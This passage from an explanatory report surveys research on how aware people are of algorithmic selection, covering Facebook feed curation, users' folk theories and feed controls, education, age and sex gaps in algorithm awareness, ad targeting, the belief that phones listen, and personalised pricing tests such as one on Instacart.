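A second study from 2015 seems at first to contradict the Illinois result. Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray asked Facebook users in an online survey whether their News Feed showed every post their friends created, and analysed the explanations they wrote. A summary on the blog of the consultancy IntoTheMinds, *Facebook : how do people perceive NewsFeed curation algorithm*, reports that 73% felt some stories were hidden. *Friend Network as Gatekeeper* (2020), a study of the Chinese app WeChat, reports that over 60% of Rader and Gray's respondents implied that the algorithmic feed had made them miss friends' posts.

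The wording probably explains part of the gap. Asking whether the feed shows *every* post hints that it might not, more than the question about Sarah does. Noticing that posts are missing is also easier than working out why. According to the same blog, only 20% of Rader and Gray's respondents suggested that an algorithm might be choosing the posts. The others could have suspected a filter without knowing what did the filtering.

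Researchers who asked open questions continued to find people who didn't suspect that their feeds were filtered. MediaShift's *New Research Shows Students Are Largely Unaware of News Personalization* (2017) describes group discussions with students that opened with the request "Tell me what you know about how the News Feed works." The students talked fluently about friending, scrolling and liking, but said little about whether Facebook prioritised some posts. Some thought that the newest stories simply went to the top.

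Most people in a US survey could identify the algorithm when researchers asked them directly. Tameez (2021) reports in Nieman Lab that 58% of the 1,010 adults surveyed in August 2020 knew that an algorithm selects the stories that might interest a Facebook user, while nearly 23% thought that journalists employed by Facebook did. The second group knew that somebody was selecting stories, so they would have given the "aware" answer to the question about Sarah even though they were wrong about who made the selection. Similarly, 74% understood that two people who search Google for the same phrase may get different results, but only 53% knew that an algorithm determines the results.

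These surveys can't be combined to show a trend, because they reached different people and asked different questions. Still, awareness that feeds are filtered at all has probably risen since 2013, and changes in the feeds themselves are one likely reason. The unaware participants in Illinois reasonably assumed that their feed contained everything their friends had posted. A video feed full of strangers' posts rules out that assumption, because nobody expects to see everything that strangers post. Its users can hardly believe that nothing was selected, though they may still believe that people choose the videos or that everyone gets the same ones.

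There is less evidence that people have learned *on what basis* feeds select posts, the fourth of the five levels. In Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don’t understand how the site’s news feed works* (2018), 53% of US adults who used Facebook said they did not understand why their feed included certain posts and not others, including 20% who said they did not understand it at all well. The latest comparable figure is in Cybersmile's *Forced Feed* (2026), part of a campaign for more user control. It reports that in an October 2025 survey of 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over, 40% said they did not understand how algorithms work on social media, and 69% wanted more insight into how the algorithm decides what they see.

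The fall from 53% to 40% is not clear evidence of progress, because the surveys covered different countries and platforms. Both also asked people to rate their own understanding, which mainly measures confidence. Someone in the 2018 survey who believed that Facebook put the newest posts first could have sincerely said that she understood her feed. Both questions also presupposed that content is selected, so neither could identify people who had never suspected this. Older people were less likely to claim understanding in 2018 and less likely to name the algorithm in 2020.

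### Folk theories and how users test them

People who know that something sorts their feed soon form ideas about how it works. *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, a 2016 paper based on interviews with 40 Facebook users who tried FeedVis, identified ten such folk theories. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories* sets them out with quotations from the users. The main ones are:

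- *Personal engagement*: the more you interact with someone, the more of their posts you see.
- *Global popularity*: posts that collect many likes and comments go to more people.
- *Format*: the type of post matters. One user was sure that plain text reached more people than a photo or video.
- *Control panel*: your own settings decide, so if you hide horoscopes, you stop getting them.
- *Loud and quiet friends*: how often people post matters, since someone who posted constantly could otherwise bury everyone else.
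- *The Eye of Providence*: Facebook sees everything, including your politics, and you can't know how.

Other users thought that the feed favoured new friends, people from the same group as the user, or original photos over shared ones. One suspected that it picked a fifth of each friend's posts at random.

Researchers can discover theories through interview studies like this one, but they can't count how many people hold them. French and Hancock (2017) used larger samples in *What's the Folk Theory?*. They collected metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds from 3,375 people, then asked 1,547 others about those metaphors. They grouped the metaphors into underlying theories using factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to go together.

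Users test their theories by changing what they do and watching the feed. Several people in the Illinois study visited a friend's page, hoping to bring that friend back into their feed. Others stopped interacting with people they wanted to see less of. One user liked posts and then hid them, to show approval without getting more of the same. People also experiment with what appears in other people's feeds, for example by commenting on their own photo to try to get more people to see it.

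Such tests are weak evidence. Suppose a woman likes ten of her cousin's posts on Monday and sees more of him on Thursday. The likes may have caused the change, but he may also have posted more that week, her other friends may have posted less, or one of his posts may have become popular with everyone. The platform may also have changed its ranking without telling her. She can't see what her feed would have looked like without the likes. If she already believes that engaging with a friend's posts makes more of them appear, Thursday's feed will seem to confirm it.

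She would have been partly right, at least about Pages and groups, because Facebook lists how often someone engages with them among its signals. It also lists how often a Page or group posts, so the theory of loud and quiet friends also had some basis, though Facebook doesn't say whether posting often helps or hurts.

A wrong theory of how a feed works can do harm. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research in which some users blocked new mothers because they thought these women posted too many baby pictures. The feed was full of baby pictures because they were popular with other users. But a wrong theory can also be useful. Quartz describes a 1986 study of home thermostats in which some people wrongly believed that turning the dial further made more heat flow, as with a tap. In some cases, they used less energy than people with the more accurate theory.

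When asked how they would change their feeds, users relied on only two of the ten Facebook theories, personal engagement and control panel. Eight of the 40 users could not think of any way to do it. One woman, who knew her feed was filtered but not how to influence it, complained that she would gladly do whatever was needed to see her cousin's story if Facebook told her what to do. Visible hints about how the feed worked, which the researchers call "seams", helped people develop theories.

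Recent work finds much the same habits on newer platforms. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes how users revise their theories with new experience and use those theories to decide what feedback to give a recommendation system. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact* (2026) notes that users still lean heavily towards theories about engagement, which spread from user to user as gossip. Users often hold several competing theories at once, and some are too confident in fragments that are wrong. The paper argues that even an extremely complex algorithm can be predictable to its users, but most social media algorithms don't meet its criteria for predictability.

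In 2024, Milton and colleagues held workshops with 21 people who had anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, and asked about their experience of feeds such as Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. The participants had plenty of cause-and-effect explanations but lacked a clear connection between what they did, how the feed changed and how it made them feel, a condition the researchers call entanglement. Some errors arose when users had to guess which actions would produce the feed they wanted, and others when they couldn't tell what their actions had done. The workshops recruited people who already used recommended content, so they can't show how common awareness is, but they suggest that people can assume an algorithm is at work and still be unable to learn from how it responds.

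### What users know about feed controls

The labelled settings that platforms offer are easier to understand than the effect of a like, but they help only users who know they exist. Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, asked 75 people on an online work platform whether each of 35 Facebook settings existed, of which 24 were real and 11 were invented. On average, people answered 23 correctly, one fewer than if they had said that every setting existed.

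The invented settings make it possible to tell knowledge of the real settings from a tendency to believe that any setting exists. A respondent might recognise 18 of the 24 real settings (75%) but also believe in 6 of the 11 invented ones (55%). She would have 23 right answers, the average, yet be only 20 percentage points more likely to believe in a real setting than in an invented one. Hsu and colleagues used a related score, on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, and the average was 0.285. They could not statistically distinguish the answers of 38 of the 75 people from guesses. Those 38 may still have known something, because with only 35 questions, the hypothetical respondent above would fall into the same group. People who spent more time on Facebook were more confident in their answers but no more accurate.

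The researchers then watched 36 other Facebook users look for six settings, such as one that gives priority to a particular friend. Everyone whose session they could analyse had trouble with at least one. People opened menus whose names matched a word in the task, searched pages for keywords that weren't there, and tried things at random. Ten people who were asked to permanently delete an account chose the option that only deactivates it. Two refused to attempt a task because they were sure Facebook wouldn't allow it. When the researchers led participants through the settings, 94% changed at least one, which suggests that many people would use controls if they could find them.

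The newer UK survey gives higher figures for awareness. Cybersmile reports that 77% knew they could mark a video as "not interested" or dislike it, 76% knew about unfollowing accounts, 57% about hiding posts containing certain words, and 50% about resetting the algorithm in an app's settings. But the list had no invented options, so the survey can't show how many people would have claimed to know about any plausible control. The list also included clearing the cache, which 72% knew as a way to change their algorithm. Clearing a cache deletes files stored on the user's device, which probably does little to a feed when the platform keeps the viewing history with the account. Only 36% of respondents felt in control of their algorithm and the content they see. In Pew's 2018 survey, 14% of Facebook users thought ordinary users had a lot of control over the feed and 28% thought they had none.

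Letting people choose their own feeds is one way to show them that posts are selected. Bluesky, a social network with over 45 million users, has let anyone build and share a feed since 2023, and it now has more than 100,000 custom feeds. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes one called Gardening, which any user can open and read about before pinning it. Someone who chooses this feed almost certainly knows that it selects posts, and she has a good chance of guessing how, since most custom feeds match keywords. The people whose posts appear in it may know less, because, as the paper notes, a feed can pick up a post that contains a keyword without the writer's knowledge. The paper also notes that many users of large platforms in general don't know what options they have for personalising their feeds.

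### Whether users notice a change in the ranking

Early evidence suggests that even people who change their feed settings may not know how their feed is ordered. Hsu and colleagues recount that participants in the Illinois study who had switched their Facebook feed from the ranked "Top Stories" to chronological order did not know that Facebook switched it back after a while. Hsu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Twitter users were more satisfied with their feeds when they could see controls, whether or not the controls worked.

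Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, measured how much a post's position influences people who don't mention it. They showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of ten posts from Reddit's popular feed, rotating the order so that different people saw the same post in different places. Participants had two minutes to pick one to three posts they wanted to read more about. Moving a post from the top to ranks six to ten cut its odds of being picked by about 40%. For example, if 25% of people would pick a post at the top, about 17% would pick it at those lower ranks.

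Afterwards, participants ticked the factors that had guided their choices. Ninety-four per cent ticked the content of the post and only 4.6% (27 people) ticked its position. The rest may have described their choices accurately. A person who reads from the top and stops after finding three good posts has chosen by content among the posts she read, although position affected which posts those were. Someone using a feed is ordinarily in the same situation, able to explain why she stopped at a post but unaware of the ones further down. The participants also could not have noticed a change of order, because each of them saw each set of posts in only one order.

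To study whether people notice a change in ranking, researchers have to alter feeds that people already know. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) did so with a browser extension that intercepted posts from Facebook, X or Reddit, ran them through a different ranking system and displayed the altered feed. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five alternative rankings or to a control group. Between July and September 2024, 17,095 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week. People remove extensions for many reasons, so removal alone isn't evidence that someone noticed the new ranking. A higher removal rate under one ranking than in the control group would be a better clue, though it still wouldn't show what people had noticed.

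Researchers could use this design for a more direct test by asking participants, before telling them which group they were in, whether anything about their feed had changed, and what. The control group's answers would show how often people report a change that never happened. Because the extension handles both the original feed and the altered one, researchers could also compare each person's account with what the software had done. Volunteers who have just installed a research tool may be more watchful than ordinary users, so if they failed to notice the changes, ordinary users probably would too.

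## Gaps in awareness by education, age and income

Small studies of Facebook users show that people can be unaware of an algorithm they use every day, but researchers need national surveys to learn which people are most likely to be unaware. Gran, Booth and Bucher (2020) reported an early one in *To be or not to be algorithm aware*. In October and November 2018, they questioned 1,624 members of a Norwegian web panel and weighted the answers to match the population by sex, age, region and education.

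### The Norwegian survey

The researchers asked people how much they knew about algorithms being used to present recommendations (on Spotify or YouTube, for example), adverts, and content such as social media feeds and online newspapers. Forty-one per cent reported no awareness, 21% low, 26% some, and 12% high or very high awareness. The question covers roughly the first two of the five levels, knowing that such systems exist and knowing that familiar services use them.

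In *Kjennskap til algoritmer* ("Awareness of algorithms"), Gran, Booth and Bucher (2021) found that 60% of people aged 50 and over reported no awareness of algorithms, compared with 27% of those aged 15 to 29. The figure was 46% for people without higher education and 24% for those with a long university education. It was 48% for women and 34% for men.

The team had also run the survey in 2016, when 58% of all respondents reported no awareness. They suggest that new European data protection rules and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, both in the news in 2018, may explain part of the improvement. Between the two surveys, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups shrank from 41 percentage points to 33, and the gap between the least and most educated shrank from 28 to 22. The gap between men and women grew from 11 to 14, but with roughly 800 men and 800 women in each survey, that increase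 could easily be chance.

The researchers also sorted people into six types. They put everyone who reported no awareness into one group, then used cluster analysis, which groups people with similar answers, to divide the other 964.

| Type | Share | Awareness | View of algorithms | Average age | Who they are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 41% | None | Not asked | 53 | 59% women; 77% finished education at upper secondary school |
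| Uncertain | 12% | Mostly low | Neutral, or positive about recommendations | 41 | 65% men |
| Affirmative | 12% | Low to high | Mostly positive | 34 | 63% men; more urban than average |
| Neutral | 11% | Some | Neutral | 39 | More with a short higher education |
| Sceptic | 14% | Low or some | Mostly negative, many unsure | 45 | More with a short higher education |
| Critical | 10% | High or very high | Negative (88% about adverts) | 39 | 65% men; more urban and more educated than average |

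The analysis used sex, age, education and place of residence as inputs, so the five aware types were bound to differ somewhat in these respects, but this doesn't affect the profile of the unaware group. People in the critical group claimed to know the most about algorithms and liked them least, so being aware of algorithms doesn't necessarily mean approving of them.

### The digital divide argument

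Research on the digital divide began with unequal access to computers and the internet, then turned to unequal skills and benefits. Gran and colleagues add algorithm awareness, a "meta-skill" that improves how people use their other digital skills. Someone who lacks it may take her feed for a fair picture of the news and not know how to change it. The researchers also say that errors in lending and hiring can go undiscovered if nobody complains.

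In *Algorithmic Knowledge Gaps*, Cotter and Reisdorf (2020) start from a 1970 hypothesis that better-off people pick up new information faster than others, so knowledge gaps can persist or widen even as everyone learns more. The Norwegian education gap narrowed, though two surveys two years apart are a weak test. Such surveys can't show that unaware people end up worse off, which the divide argument also depends on.

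### How large the gaps are elsewhere

Four other surveys measured awareness in different ways. Cotter and Reisdorf asked American internet users how much influence six factors, such as location and past searches, had on their search results. All six have some influence, so higher ratings earned higher scores. *Investigating Algorithmic Misconceptions in a Media Context* (Zarouali, Helberger and de Vreese, 2021) asked Dutch adults to mark five statements true or false. All five were false, such as the claim that algorithms are free of bias. *Awareness of Algorithmic Selection and Attitudes in Switzerland* (Latzer, Festic and Kappeler, 2020) used ten statements, some true and some false, with an "unsure" option. *Artificial intelligence and the dawn of an algorithmic divide* (Eder and Sjøvaag, 2024) analysed face-to-face interviews in which Germans rated their own knowledge.

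| Survey | Sample | Result compared | Education | Age | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gran and colleagues | 1,624 people in Norway, 2018 | Reported no awareness | Low 46%, high 24% | 50+ 60%, 15–29 27% | Women 48%, men 34% |
| Cotter and Reisdorf | 2,018 US internet users, 2017 | Link with knowledge score, after controls | +0.11 | −0.12 | No clear difference |
| Zarouali and colleagues | 2,106 Dutch adults, 2019 | Average misconceptions out of five | Low 3.3, high 1.9 | 55+ 3.0, 18–34 2.3 | Women 3.0, men 2.4 |
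| Latzer and colleagues | 1,202 Swiss internet users, 2018–19 | At least eight of ten right | Low 31%, high 50% | 66+ 22%, under 46 45–47% | Women 30%, men 48% |
| Eder and Sjøvaag | 545 people in Germany, 2022 | Did not know the term "algorithm" | Low 46%, high 3% | Over 75 49%, 18–24 8% | Women 23%, men 15% |

The American figures are standardised coefficients. A person one standard deviation above average in education scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on knowledge, with the other factors held constant. That is a small difference, though the sample may understate it because most respondents had at least some college education. The Dutch averages come from adding up the shares who believed each statement. (The paper gives an overall average of 2.31 misconceptions, but its own percentages add up to 2.7, and 2.3 is the average number of *right* answers.)

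*Being aware of algorithmic personalization?* (Eder and Sehl, 2026) compared 3,030 people in Germany, France and the United Kingdom, surveyed in January 2021. Awareness that algorithms personalise news differed by age, sex, political interest and platform. These differences were statistically significant, but in a sample that large, a gap of about four percentage points between two halves would be significant too.

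All of these samples come from Europe or the United States. The widest comparison is a 28-country study of attitudes to AI in journalism, which Eder and Sjøvaag summarise. It also found more awareness among men, younger people and more educated people. However, it measured whether people had heard or read about AI, which is easier than knowing what an algorithm does.

### Schooling

Education is the most reliable predictor of awareness in these surveys. In the American study, its coefficient fell only from 0.11 to 0.09 when Cotter and Reisdorf controlled for how often and for how many purposes people searched. In the Netherlands, the most educated held 1.4 fewer misconceptions than the least educated, or 0.7 fewer after adjustment for age, sex and where people got their information.

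The two studies are more convincing together than separately. If less educated people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, the American questions would overstate their awareness and make the gap look too small, while the Dutch questions would understate it and make the gap look too large. The gap appears in both studies, so a habit of agreeing can't be the whole explanation, though it may have inflated the Dutch figures. Among people who accepted all five false statements, 74% said they had no source of information about algorithms, and some of them may have just ticked "true" five times.

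Education seems to matter for reasons other than lessons about algorithms. It may lead people to follow the news, or to work with colleagues who know about technology. Only about 9% of the Dutch respondents with no misconceptions named school as a source, and naming it made no reliable difference once the researchers accounted for other sources. In Switzerland, 42% of highly educated users had learned about algorithms at school, university or work, not much more than the 35% of those with little education. The difference was larger for newspapers and television, at 60% and 43%.

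Differences in vocabulary also explain part of the gap. The German interviewers asked half their respondents about "algorithms" and the other half about "artificial intelligence". Among people with less education, 46% didn't know the term "algorithms", but only 26% didn't know "artificial intelligence". The gap between them and the highly educated was 43 points for "algorithms" and 21 for "artificial intelligence". Gran and colleagues acknowledge that by using the word "algorithms", they risked missing people who knew of them by another name.

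Asking about a concrete use reduces this problem, but the gap remains. The German interviewers asked whether people knew that such programs select news for internet users. Judging by the published figures, about 45% of the least educated knew, compared with 76% of the most educated.

### Frequency and variety of use

Cotter and Reisdorf call algorithms "experience technologies", which people come to understand mainly by using them. To test this, they asked people how often they used a search engine and how often they used one for each of eight purposes, such as following the news or finding entertainment. People who searched more often knew more about algorithms, with a coefficient of 0.22. When the researchers added variety of use to the model, the coefficient for frequency fell to 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient for variety was 0.46, about five times that for education.

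People who use search engines for more purposes may learn more about how they work. Someone who searches for her bank's name ten times a day sees the same result each time. If she also looks for restaurants, news and shoes, she has more chances to notice that the results depend on where she is or what she searched for before. But people who understand search engines may also find more uses for them. And some people choose high answers on any scale, which would strengthen the link between variety of use and knowledge because high answers raised scores on both measures.

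Variety of use seems to explain much of the age gap. The coefficient for age shrank from −0.12 to −0.08 when frequency of use was included. When variety was added as well, it shrank to −0.04 and was no longer statistically significant. So older Americans who used search engines for as many purposes as younger ones knew roughly as much.

Awareness is roughly level among adults up to their mid-40s and lower among older people. In Norway in 2018, people aged 30 to 49 were as aware as those under 30, and in Switzerland, users up to 45 scored about the same. In Germany, 11% of people aged 55 to 64 didn't know the word "algorithm", compared with 27% of those aged 65 to 74 and 49% of those over 75. Many young people also misunderstand algorithms. Of the Dutch respondents under 35, 45% believed that algorithms work entirely without human influence, and Zarouali and colleagues warn against assuming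 that "digital natives" need no help.

### Confidence in answering surveys

Men may report more awareness than women partly because they are more willing to claim it. Gran and colleagues raise this possibility, as do Eder and Sjøvaag, who note that research on overconfidence in self-reports is inconclusive. The Swiss survey allows a direct check because respondents both rated their understanding and took a test.

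Eighty-four per cent of Swiss men and 64% of women said they understood the term "algorithm", a gap of 20 points. On the test, 48% of men and 30% of women got at least eight answers right, a gap of 18 points. Comparing these gaps can mislead because claiming to understand the term was much easier than getting eight answers right. Odds, the share who succeed divided by the share who don't, give a fairer comparison. Men's odds were 3.0 times women's for the self-rating and 2.2 times for the test. The equivalent ratios for education were 2.4 and 2.2. The sex gap therefore seems somewhat smaller on the test than in the self-rating, and the education gap seems almost the same, but a sample of 1,202 is too small to settle either point.

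Even the test may favour confident people, because "unsure" earned no points and women may have been less willing to guess, as in the Pew quiz. Grzymek and Puntschuh (2019), in *What Europe Knows and Thinks About Algorithms*, cite research on political surveys that found the same reluctance. The Dutch test offered only true or false, and women still held 0.4 more misconceptions after adjustment for age, education and information sources. In the American study, which controlled for people's confidence in their own search skills, men and women did equally well. The sex gap is therefore less certain than the education gap, and its apparent size depends a good deal on the questions.

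### Income

The Norwegian, Dutch and Swiss analyses divide people by education but not by income. Cotter and Reisdorf included both education and income, with nine income bands from under $10,000 to over $100,000. Once they held education and age constant, income had a coefficient of 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. People with higher incomes did use search engines slightly more often and for more purposes, but this would have added very little to their knowledge.

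More recent figures seem to contradict this. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 60% of people with upper incomes had heard a lot about AI, compared with 44% of those with lower incomes. One in five people with lower incomes had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 4% of those with upper incomes.

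Both results can be true because Pew compared whole income groups, which also differ in education, age and type of work, while Cotter and Reisdorf compared people of similar education and age. A well-paid lawyer may know about chatbots because of her degree and her job, and a badly paid lawyer might know just as much. The surveys also measured different things. A borrower who has heard of ChatGPT may not know that her bank scores applicants, so the 2026 figures can't show how income affects awareness of such decisions.

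### Whether the gaps are narrowing

Nearly everyone in the United States has now heard of AI, so the gaps in basic awareness have almost closed. In February 2026, only 6% of people with lower incomes and 6% of those aged 65 and over had heard nothing about it. Groups still differ in how much they have heard. Sixty-one per cent of adults under 30 had heard a lot, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. Thirty per cent of the oldest group had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 5% of the youngest.

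American women are now about as likely as men to use chatbots, but they still report hearing less about AI. Men were 11 percentage points more likely to use chatbots two years earlier. By 2026, 50% of men and 47% of women used them, and Gottfried and colleagues consider the gap closed. Yet 55% of men and only 41% of women said they had heard a lot about AI. Men were still more likely to use chatbots daily (27% against 20%), and they may also be more willing to say they have heard "a lot". These are self-reports about AI in general, so they can't be used to extend the Norwegian trend, and awareness of algorithmic decisions could be changing differently.

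### Whether the people most exposed know least

The European survey by Grzymek and Puntschuh comes closest to testing this. In September 2018, they asked 10,960 people across the European Union which of seven listed uses of algorithms they knew about. Of all respondents, 36% knew that algorithms help to assess creditworthiness and 31% that they help to preselect job applicants. Among people aged 16 to 25, many of whom would soon be looking for work, the figures were 27% and 29%, the lowest of any age group. The difference for hiring is very small, but the nine-point difference for credit is harder to dismiss.

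Young people were also the most likely never to have heard of algorithms (24%, compared with 11% of those aged 56 to 65), the reverse of the Norwegian pattern. This may be partly because the Norwegian question mentioned Spotify, YouTube and social media, which young people use heavily. In the European survey, too, younger people knew more about personalised adverts and online dating. They seem to know more about the algorithms they encounter every day than about those that will be used to judge them later.

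Less educated people were also less aware. Thirty-one per cent of the least educated Europeans recognised none of the seven uses, compared with 12% of the most educated. But who is exposed to an algorithm depends on the decision it is used for. A retired woman in rural Norway fits the profile of the unaware group, yet she is unlikely to be screened by an employer's software. Exposure may also teach people about these decisions, as it did for some residents around Pittsburgh. Age and education are therefore rough proxies for exposure. A better survey would ask people whether they had recently applied for a job, a loan or a benefit, and then compare what applicants and non-applicants knew.

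## Targeted advertising and personalised prices

Almost everyone who goes online sees targeted adverts, whereas most people apply for a job or a loan only occasionally. People can often guess that software chose an advert because its subject matches something they did, but a personalised price looks like any other price.

### How an advert reaches a person

The job seeker who saw a used-car advert in her feed had been supplying data for it long before that morning. *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead, 2019) describes how Facebook collected and used such data at the time. The company recorded what its users posted, liked, commented on and shared. Millions of companies and organisations had also put the Facebook pixel, a small piece of tracking code, on their websites, and it sent Facebook data about what its users did there. Advertisers could also link purchases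 in physical shops to people who had seen their adverts, then look for other users who resembled the buyers. Facebook's software used all this data to infer each user's interests and sort users into categories that advertisers could choose from.

Large platforms typically fill each advertising space through an automated auction that takes a fraction of a second. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a car dealer offers $4 for a click and a shoe shop offers $1. The software predicts a 1% chance that the job seeker will click on the car advert and a 3% chance that she will click on the shoe advert. The car advert is worth $4 × 0.01 = 4 cents to the platform and the shoe advert $1 × 0.03 = 3 cents, so she sees the car advert. If the software had predicted a 0.5% chance that she would click on the car advert, she would have seen the shoe advert.

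She can see the car and the dealer's name, but not the bids, the predictions or the adverts that lost. She may think that the dealer picked her, although the dealer probably picked only a category and left the rest to the platform. If the dealer asked for people who resemble its past customers, she saw the advert partly because of what strangers did, and she couldn't work that out from her own behaviour.

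### Facebook's list of interests

Facebook let users see part of their profile on a page called "Your ad preferences". In September 2018, Hitlin and colleagues directed a representative sample of 963 US Facebook users to that page and asked what they saw there. Eighty-eight per cent found that Facebook had put them in categories, and a third had 21 or more.

Seventy-four per cent of Facebook users had not known that the list existed. Of all users, including those without a list, 59% called their list very or somewhat accurate and 27% called it inaccurate. Among users who had a list, these shares were about 67% and 31%. Fifty-one per cent of all users were uncomfortable that Facebook had made such a list. This share was 78% among those who thought their list was inaccurate and 48% among those who thought it was accurate.

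The 74% figure measures whether people knew about the page, not whether they knew about profiling. In another Pew survey a few months earlier, 79% of US social media users thought it would be easy for platforms to work out their hobbies and interests. Many people probably knew that Facebook could profile them but not that they could look at the result. Even those who read the list could not tell which interest, if any, had caused them to see a particular advert, so it gave them only general information about level four, not about their own case.

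According to Next TV's *Survey*, Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne responded that the company wanted people to understand its ad settings and controls. But the ad settings page evidently wasn't obvious to everyone, because the researchers had to exclude some people who couldn't log in or find it even with step-by-step directions.

### Seventeen true-or-false statements

Joseph Turow, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, has tested Americans' knowledge of commercial data use for two decades. For *Open to Exploitation*, Turow, Feldman and Meltzer (2005) asked 1,500 adult internet users 17 questions by telephone, nearly all of them true or false. Respondents averaged seven correct answers. About two-thirds said they knew how to keep online sellers from taking advantage of them, but they scored no better than the rest.

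Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), in *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, gave a new set of 17 statements to 2,014 adults in August and September 2022, mostly online. Adding up the shares who answered each statement correctly gives an average of a little over six. Most of the statements were new, so the two averages can't show a trend, but three were close enough to compare:

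| Statement | 2005: right / wrong / don't know | 2022: right / wrong / don't know |
|---|---|---|
| An online store may legally charge people different prices (true) | 38% / 29% / 33% | 38% / 25% / 38% |
| Travel comparison sites must include the lowest airline prices (false) | 32% / 37% / 31% | 28% / 23% / 49% |
| A site with a privacy policy won't share my information (false) | 25% / 59% / 16% | 44% / 33% / 23% |

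In all three rows, fewer people held the false belief in 2022, but the share who knew the right answer clearly rose only for the privacy-policy statement. For the other two, "don't know" mostly replaced wrong answers. The change of method may explain some of that, since people find it easier to admit ignorance on a screen than to an interviewer. The wording also changed. The 2005 price statement was about different people at the same time of day, and the 2022 one was about people in different places.

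In 2022, Turow and colleagues gave an F to the 77% of respondents who got nine or fewer of 17 answers right. Only one person got 16 right, and nobody got all 17. But the grade makes people look more misinformed than they were, because "don't know" counted as wrong. Someone who tossed a coin for every statement would have had a 69% chance of an F. On 15 of the 17 statements, more people chose "don't know" than the wrong answer. The exceptions were the privacy-policy statement and the one about phones that listen.

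### The belief that phones listen

In 2022, 44% of Americans believed that some social media platforms use people's smartphones to listen to conversations and choose adverts. Forty per cent didn't know, and 16% said it was false, which Turow and colleagues give as the correct answer. The survey statement referred to the phone's "speakers", presumably meaning the microphone, but this slip seems unlikely to explain many of the 44%.

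Tests support the answer "false", though they can't settle it for every app. In 2018, computer scientists at Northeastern University reported examining more than 17,000 Android apps and finding none that secretly recorded conversations and sent out the audio. They did find apps that sent images or video of the user's screen to other companies. Their method could have missed an app that turned speech into text on the phone and sent only the text.

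The belief is a case of over-attribution. A woman who talks about frying pans and then sees an advert for one is probably right that software chose the advert, but she is wrong to think it acted on what she said.

Coincidence alone can produce adverts that seem to be based on someone's conversations. Suppose a person sees 50 adverts a day, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of matching something they talked about that day. They can expect 3 matches in a 30-day month (50 × 30 ÷ 500), and may well remember those three and forget the other 1,497 adverts.

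Sometimes the same thing prompts both the conversation and the advert. A smart TV can help advertisers send adverts to a viewer's phone based on the programme she is watching, which 55% of people in the 2022 survey knew. A cooking programme may prompt both her remark about frying pans and the advert, without any device hearing her. Turow and colleagues worry that people who believe their phones listen to them focus on the wrong concerns. The woman might, for example, switch off her microphone but do nothing about the tracking of her browsing.

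### Why a personalised price is harder to notice

In Turow's 2005 survey, 80% of respondents knew that companies could follow them across many websites, but only 21% thought that the information they gave online stores would often determine what they paid. Respondents objected strongly to the idea, and 84% said websites should have to disclose when they charge people different prices.

A shopper normally sees one price, and nothing about it tells her what anyone else would pay. Comparing it with a friend's price helps only if the two shoppers are matched, meaning that they want the same goods from the same shop at the same moment. Suppose Rosa and Ben each fill an online basket with the same groceries. The shop raises all its prices by 4% at noon, and its software always charges Ben 5% more than Rosa because of his shopping history:

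| | 11 a.m. | 1 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| **Rosa** | **$50.00** | $52.00 |
| **Ben** | $52.50 | **$54.60** |

Rosa shops at 11 and Ben at 1, so they see only the two prices in bold. Ben pays $4.60 more, of which $2.00 comes from the general price rise and $2.60 from his profile. They can't separate the two amounts without one of the prices they didn't see. A general price change can also hide the effect of Ben's profile. If the shop had cut its prices by 5% at noon, Ben would have paid $49.88, and they would have concluded that everyone paid about the same.

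A shopper can sometimes test for personalised pricing on her own. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, describes an investigation in which a television cost $499 in the Target app inside a store and $599 in its car park. She can repeat this test for location by moving, but she can't change her income or past purchases to see whether they affect the price. ConsumerAffairs' *Algorithmic pricing law takes effect in New York* suggests watching for a price that changes after logging in, but the price might have changed anyway.

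If Rosa and Ben look at the same second and still see different prices, even this perfectly matched comparison can't show whether the software used what it knows about them or assigned the prices at random. *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013), an early attempt to compare online prices with volunteers' help, treated finding price variation and attributing it to discrimination as separate problems. Solving the second problem takes many shoppers and information about who they are.

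### The Instacart price test

*Same Cart Different Price* (2025), by the US economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative, describes a test on that scale. Groundwork worked with Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union to study Instacart, a large grocery delivery platform. In September 2025, they ran five sessions covering three Safeway stores and two Target stores. Participants, most of them on a video call, added the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. The researchers generally had them choose in-store pick-up to keep delivery costs out of the comparison.

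The test involved 437 people, but many of their files were incomplete or showed the wrong product, so the researchers analysed 193. They found more than one price for 74% of the items. For those items, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs had five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. Whole baskets varied less, by about 7% on average, partly because a shopper with high prices for most items could still have the lowest price for a few. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same basket came to $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

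Groundwork Collaborative estimates that such differences could amount to about $1,200 a year for a household of four, or 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a household spends on groceries. This figure is better read as an upper range than as a typical loss, because it compares a family that always gets the highest basket price with one that always gets the lowest.

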